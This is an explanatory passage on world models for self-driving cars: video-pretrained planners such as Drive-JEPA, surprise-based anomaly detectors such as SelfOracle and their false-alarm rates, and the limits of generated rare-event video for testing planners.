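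Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. Expanding the collection from 2 million to 22 million videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tasks by only 1.0 point, and a larger network added 1.5 points. Meta then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a second predictor that also receives the robot's actions. Planning with this predictor let robot arms in two new labs pick up and place unfamiliar objects. This is good evidence that predicted features can support planning, but the experiments didn't test planning in fast traffic.

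### Pretraining a driving planner

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive-JEPA*, continued V-JEPA 2's training on 330 hours of front-camera driving video. They then added a small decoder that learned to plan from human drivers' paths, without annotated objects or maps. The same decoder with other pretrained networks gave these scores on NAVSIM:

| Network | Pretraining data | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|---|
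| ResNet34 | Labelled photographs | 76.0 |
| DINOv2 | Unlabelled images | 76.1 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 83.4 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Mostly internet video | 86.1 |
| V-JEPA 2, trained further | Driving video as well | 89.0 |

The 10-point gap between DINOv2 and V-JEPA 2 suggests that networks learn something useful from video that they don't learn from single images, presumably motion. But two other pretrained networks failed to train at all with this decoder, so the set-up may have suited some networks better than others. A score of 89.0 doesn't prove that the planner reacts to traffic, since the Bosch planner scored higher without seeing the current scene.

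The benefit was much smaller in the full planner, which also learns from simulator scores that depend on annotations. Wang and colleagues tested the planner on NAVSIM v2, which adds checks on traffic rules and smoothness.

| Version of the planner | NAVSIM v2 score |
|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 84.1 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 85.8 |
| V-JEPA 2 with driving video | 86.1 |
| The same, also trained on several good paths per scene | 84.5 |
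| The same, with a preference for paths close to the previous choice | 87.8 |

Replacing ResNet34 with V-JEPA 2 added 1.7 points, but the new network has about 15 times as many parameters, which may explain some of the gain. Pretraining on driving video added only 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues ran each version once, so a difference that small could be due to chance. Training on several paths made the car's successive choices less consistent, which lowered the score until the last step corrected it.

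Pretraining may therefore help most when annotations are scarce, because a planner trained on annotated scenes can learn the same things in other ways. The full planner scored 93.7 on the original NAVSIM, about the same as INTERACT, which also uses V-JEPA 2 features. In the Bench2Drive simulator, the full planner completed 36.8% of routes in time and without a violation, slightly more than any of the planners it was compared with. None of these tests separately measures how well the planner handles unforeseen objects.

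### Measuring surprise

A model that predicts the future can also flag moments when its prediction fails. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

$$S_{t+1} = -\log p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

An event with a predicted probability of 50% has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% has a surprise of 4.6.

Many systems use prediction error instead, which ranks events the same way only if the model's uncertainty is constant. In the pedestrian example, a model that predicts 0 makes the same error whether the pedestrian steps forward or back. It would make no error if the pedestrian stayed at 0, so the impossible outcome would look the least surprising.

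*Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026), a system for robots, divides the prediction error by the model's predicted uncertainty. This should prevent alarms over things like blowing leaves. But if a strange object makes the model more uncertain, the division also weakens the alarm the object should cause.

### From SelfOracle to dashcam video

*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) traces the use of prediction error to detect changes in an agent's surroundings to 2006. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) applied a similar idea to driving with SelfOracle.

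The best version of SelfOracle works from the current camera image rather than predicting future ones. It compresses the image, rebuilds it and measures the error, which should be larger for unfamiliar images. The researchers trained it on sunny driving in a simulator and set an error threshold that about 5% of normal driving should exceed. They then ran three driving networks in darkness, rain, snow and fog, where the car sometimes crashed or left the road.

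SelfOracle gave a warning before 405 of 526 failures (77%), along with 1,027 false alarms in the altered conditions. In sunny driving, it wrongly flagged 4.6% of roughly three-second windows, or about 55 an hour. The paper's introduction gives a false alarm rate of 1%, which doesn't match its results table. A stricter threshold cut false alarms in sunny driving to about two an hour but caught only 56% of failures.

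Another version predicted each frame from the previous ones. It caught only 9.8% of failures at the first threshold, but it raised no false alarms in sunny driving. Across all thresholds, it separated dangerous windows from normal ones almost as well as the best version, so it missed failures mostly because the first threshold was too high.

Stocco and Calzana found that warnings could come up to six seconds ahead, but they caution that their simulated weather changed gradually. An early alarm may therefore have detected only rain that had already started.

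*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) retested SelfOracle in the same simulator and compared it with an ensemble of five driving networks, which raises an alarm when the networks disagree about how to steer. The table gives averages for warnings one to three seconds ahead.

| Cause of failure | Failures SelfOracle caught | SelfOracle's alarms that were correct | Failures the ensemble caught | Ensemble's alarms that were correct |
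|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or darkness | 95% | 72% | 100% | 42% |
| Moderate weather | 84% | 44% | 89% | 91% |
| Faulty driving network in sunshine | 57% | 65% | 92% | 100% |

SelfOracle did worst when the driving network was faulty but the scene was familiar, because it checks the image, not the driving. Comparing several driving networks addresses such faults more directly. These tests covered lane keeping at up to 30 mph, so they provide little evidence about encounters with a mattress or a running child.

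Results on real video are weaker. Researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random abnormal frame gets a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%. *Text-Driven Traffic Anomaly Detection with Temporal High-Frequency Modeling in Driving Videos* (2024) lists 64.3% for an older reconstruction method on DoTA, a collection of 4,677 dashcam clips.

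An alarm based on prediction error can also come too late to prevent a crash. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (2025) explains that the error rises when a car swerves or another vehicle hits it, because the view changes abruptly. If the car slowly closes in on the vehicle ahead, the error stays low because each frame is easy to predict from the last. The proposed system therefore also checks whether the scene itself is rare.

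*SENSE-VAD* (2026), a newer test, uses events that are abnormal because of their meaning. For example, a child running away from a guardian can move exactly like a child running towards one. A method that predicts future frames scored an AUC of 44.56% on this test, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Two methods based on vision-language models scored about 51%, barely better than guessing.

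### Probable images and harmless surprises

Even an exact measure of surprise can fail to flag unfamiliar images. If images have 1,000 pixels that each vary independently around middle grey with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable single image is uniform grey, although it practically never occurs. The surprise of a typical image is about 500 higher because its pixels all deviate a little. Generative models can therefore assign less surprise to a plain, unfamiliar image than to the varied images they were trained on.

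Eric Nalisnick and colleagues found this in real networks in 2018. Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers than to those of animals and vehicles. A driving model might likewise give the blank side of an overturned white lorry a higher probability than an ordinary road scene.

Surprise also differs from danger. A digital billboard that changes its picture is surprising but harmless. A pedestrian walking steadily into the car's path is easy to predict despite the danger. A ladder on the road may be surprising only when it first comes into view. Later frames show the same ladder slightly larger each time, so the surprise can fade even as the car gets closer to hitting it.

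The right response to surprise depends on its cause. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use it to detect faulty sensors. They measure how much a new observation changes the model's estimate of the scene:

$$\text{KL}\big(q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t \mid h_t)\big)$$

Here $h_t$ summarises the past, $x_t$ is the new observation and $z_t$ is the estimated state. In the CARLA simulator, surprise rose as the researchers added more noise. Their system ignored the sensors that caused the surprise, so it could still drive well when several had failed, as long as at least one worked.

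Ignoring a sensor with surprising readings is sensible if the cause is glare on the lens. But if only the camera shows a ladder, the same rule could remove the ladder from the car's description of the road. Zollicoffer and colleagues also describe a single-sensor version, which replaces a badly corrupted image with the system's own prediction. If a ladder triggered that replacement, the predicted image would probably show an empty road.

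### Generating rare events

Engineers can also use these models to produce video of events that are too rare to wait for or too dangerous to stage. They might take a recording of a street, add a sofa falling from a trailer, and generate what the cameras would show. If they specified the sofa's position in advance, that position can serve as a label, so no one has to add it by hand.

A video prediction model can be used to test a planner. The planner chooses an action, the model generates the next frames in response, and the process repeats. Other road users could then react to the car, unlike in NAVSIM's replayed scenes.

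Wayve, Waymo and NVIDIA all have models of this kind. Wayve's GAIA-1, from 2023, predicts discrete tokens and uses diffusion to turn them into video. Later GAIA models generate several camera views at once and let engineers control features such as the weather and the positions of other vehicles. Waymo's World Model, announced in February 2026, builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind, and produces both camera images and lidar data. Waymo's example scenes include a tornado and an elephant on the road. NVIDIA's Cosmos is a family of general video models that other developers can adapt to driving.

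There is much less evidence of a benefit than the demonstrations suggest. NVIDIA researchers reported in 2025 that adding generated video to the training data improved the detection of lanes and vehicles. This result is useful but concerns recorded data. To show a benefit on the road, a company would have to compare failure rates with and without the generated training data, and no such comparison appears to be public.

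Realistic pictures are weak evidence that a model is useful for driving. Assran and colleagues point out that research on video generation for robots has often emphasised image quality over planning. Wang and colleagues warn that training on paths chosen by a simulator may pass the simulator's faults on to the real car. Generated video poses a similar risk.

Generated scenes also distort how often events appear in the training data. If falling sofas make up 1% of the training scenes but one in ten million real ones, a forecaster may predict them far too often, and the car may brake for securely tied furniture. Developers can correct for this by giving generated scenes less weight, but they need an estimate of the true frequency to choose the weight. They need the same estimate to convert a pass rate in generated tests into a failure rate per mile.

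### Where predicted futures go wrong

Video models that predict frame by frame accumulate errors, as slot models do. Suppose each step adds a position error of 1 centimetre and enlarges the existing error by 10%. At ten steps per second, the error is about 16 centimetres after one second and 4.4 metres after four. These numbers are invented, but errors that compound this way can make a prediction unusable by the fourth second even if the first second is convincing.

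The growing errors can also mislead software that judges the predicted video. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) describes a way to predict whether a camera-controlled car will stay on its track. The safety estimates become unreliable as predicted images drift away from the real images used in training. Adapting the safety evaluator to the changed images, without new labels, reduced false positives. The tests used simple simulations and small physical cars.

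Hu lists memory for hidden objects among the basic requirements of a driving world model. If a pedestrian walks behind a van in a generated video and never comes out, a planner trained on that video may learn that hidden people disappear. A pedestrian who appears from nowhere could teach it to brake for no reason. A correct model would have to keep track of the hidden pedestrian and also allow for someone it has never observed.

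The physics in a generated video can be wrong even if every frame looks sharp. A car might pass through a barrier, or a heavy crate might bounce like an empty box. Ordinary driving recordings contain few collisions, so they provide little evidence of what should happen in one. A planner tested on generated video could pass because the video wrongly shows an impact as harmless.

### Can a model simulate what its data lack?

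Supporters can reasonably argue that a model doesn't need a recording of every event. Internet video contains elephants and streets, so a general model can combine them even if no car in the fleet has recorded an elephant. The generated video is probably good enough to test whether a detector picks up a large, unfamiliar animal.

Predicting video may not be enough to test what the car should do next. The model needs to predict how the elephant would react to an approaching car, and it may have no relevant examples. In the block-pushing experiments described earlier, every model failed when the object had a new shape. A video model trained on far more data may do better, but video that looks plausible may still show the wrong movement.

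Engineers also have to decide which scenes the model generates. If they request specific events, such as an elephant, the generated video covers only what they have thought of, much like a longer list of labels. They could instead let the model generate scenes at random. But if an event appears in one of every million training clips and the model reproduces that frequency, they would need to generate about a million clips to get one example. Steering the model towards rare scenes would speed up the search, but the software would then need a way to tell rare but possible events from impossible ones.

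Researchers could test this by removing all recordings of one real event, such as cargo falling from a lorry, from a model's training data. They would then have the model generate the event and compare the cargo's motion and nearby drivers' responses with the removed recordings. The pretraining data would need the same filtering, which is hard with a million hours of internet video.
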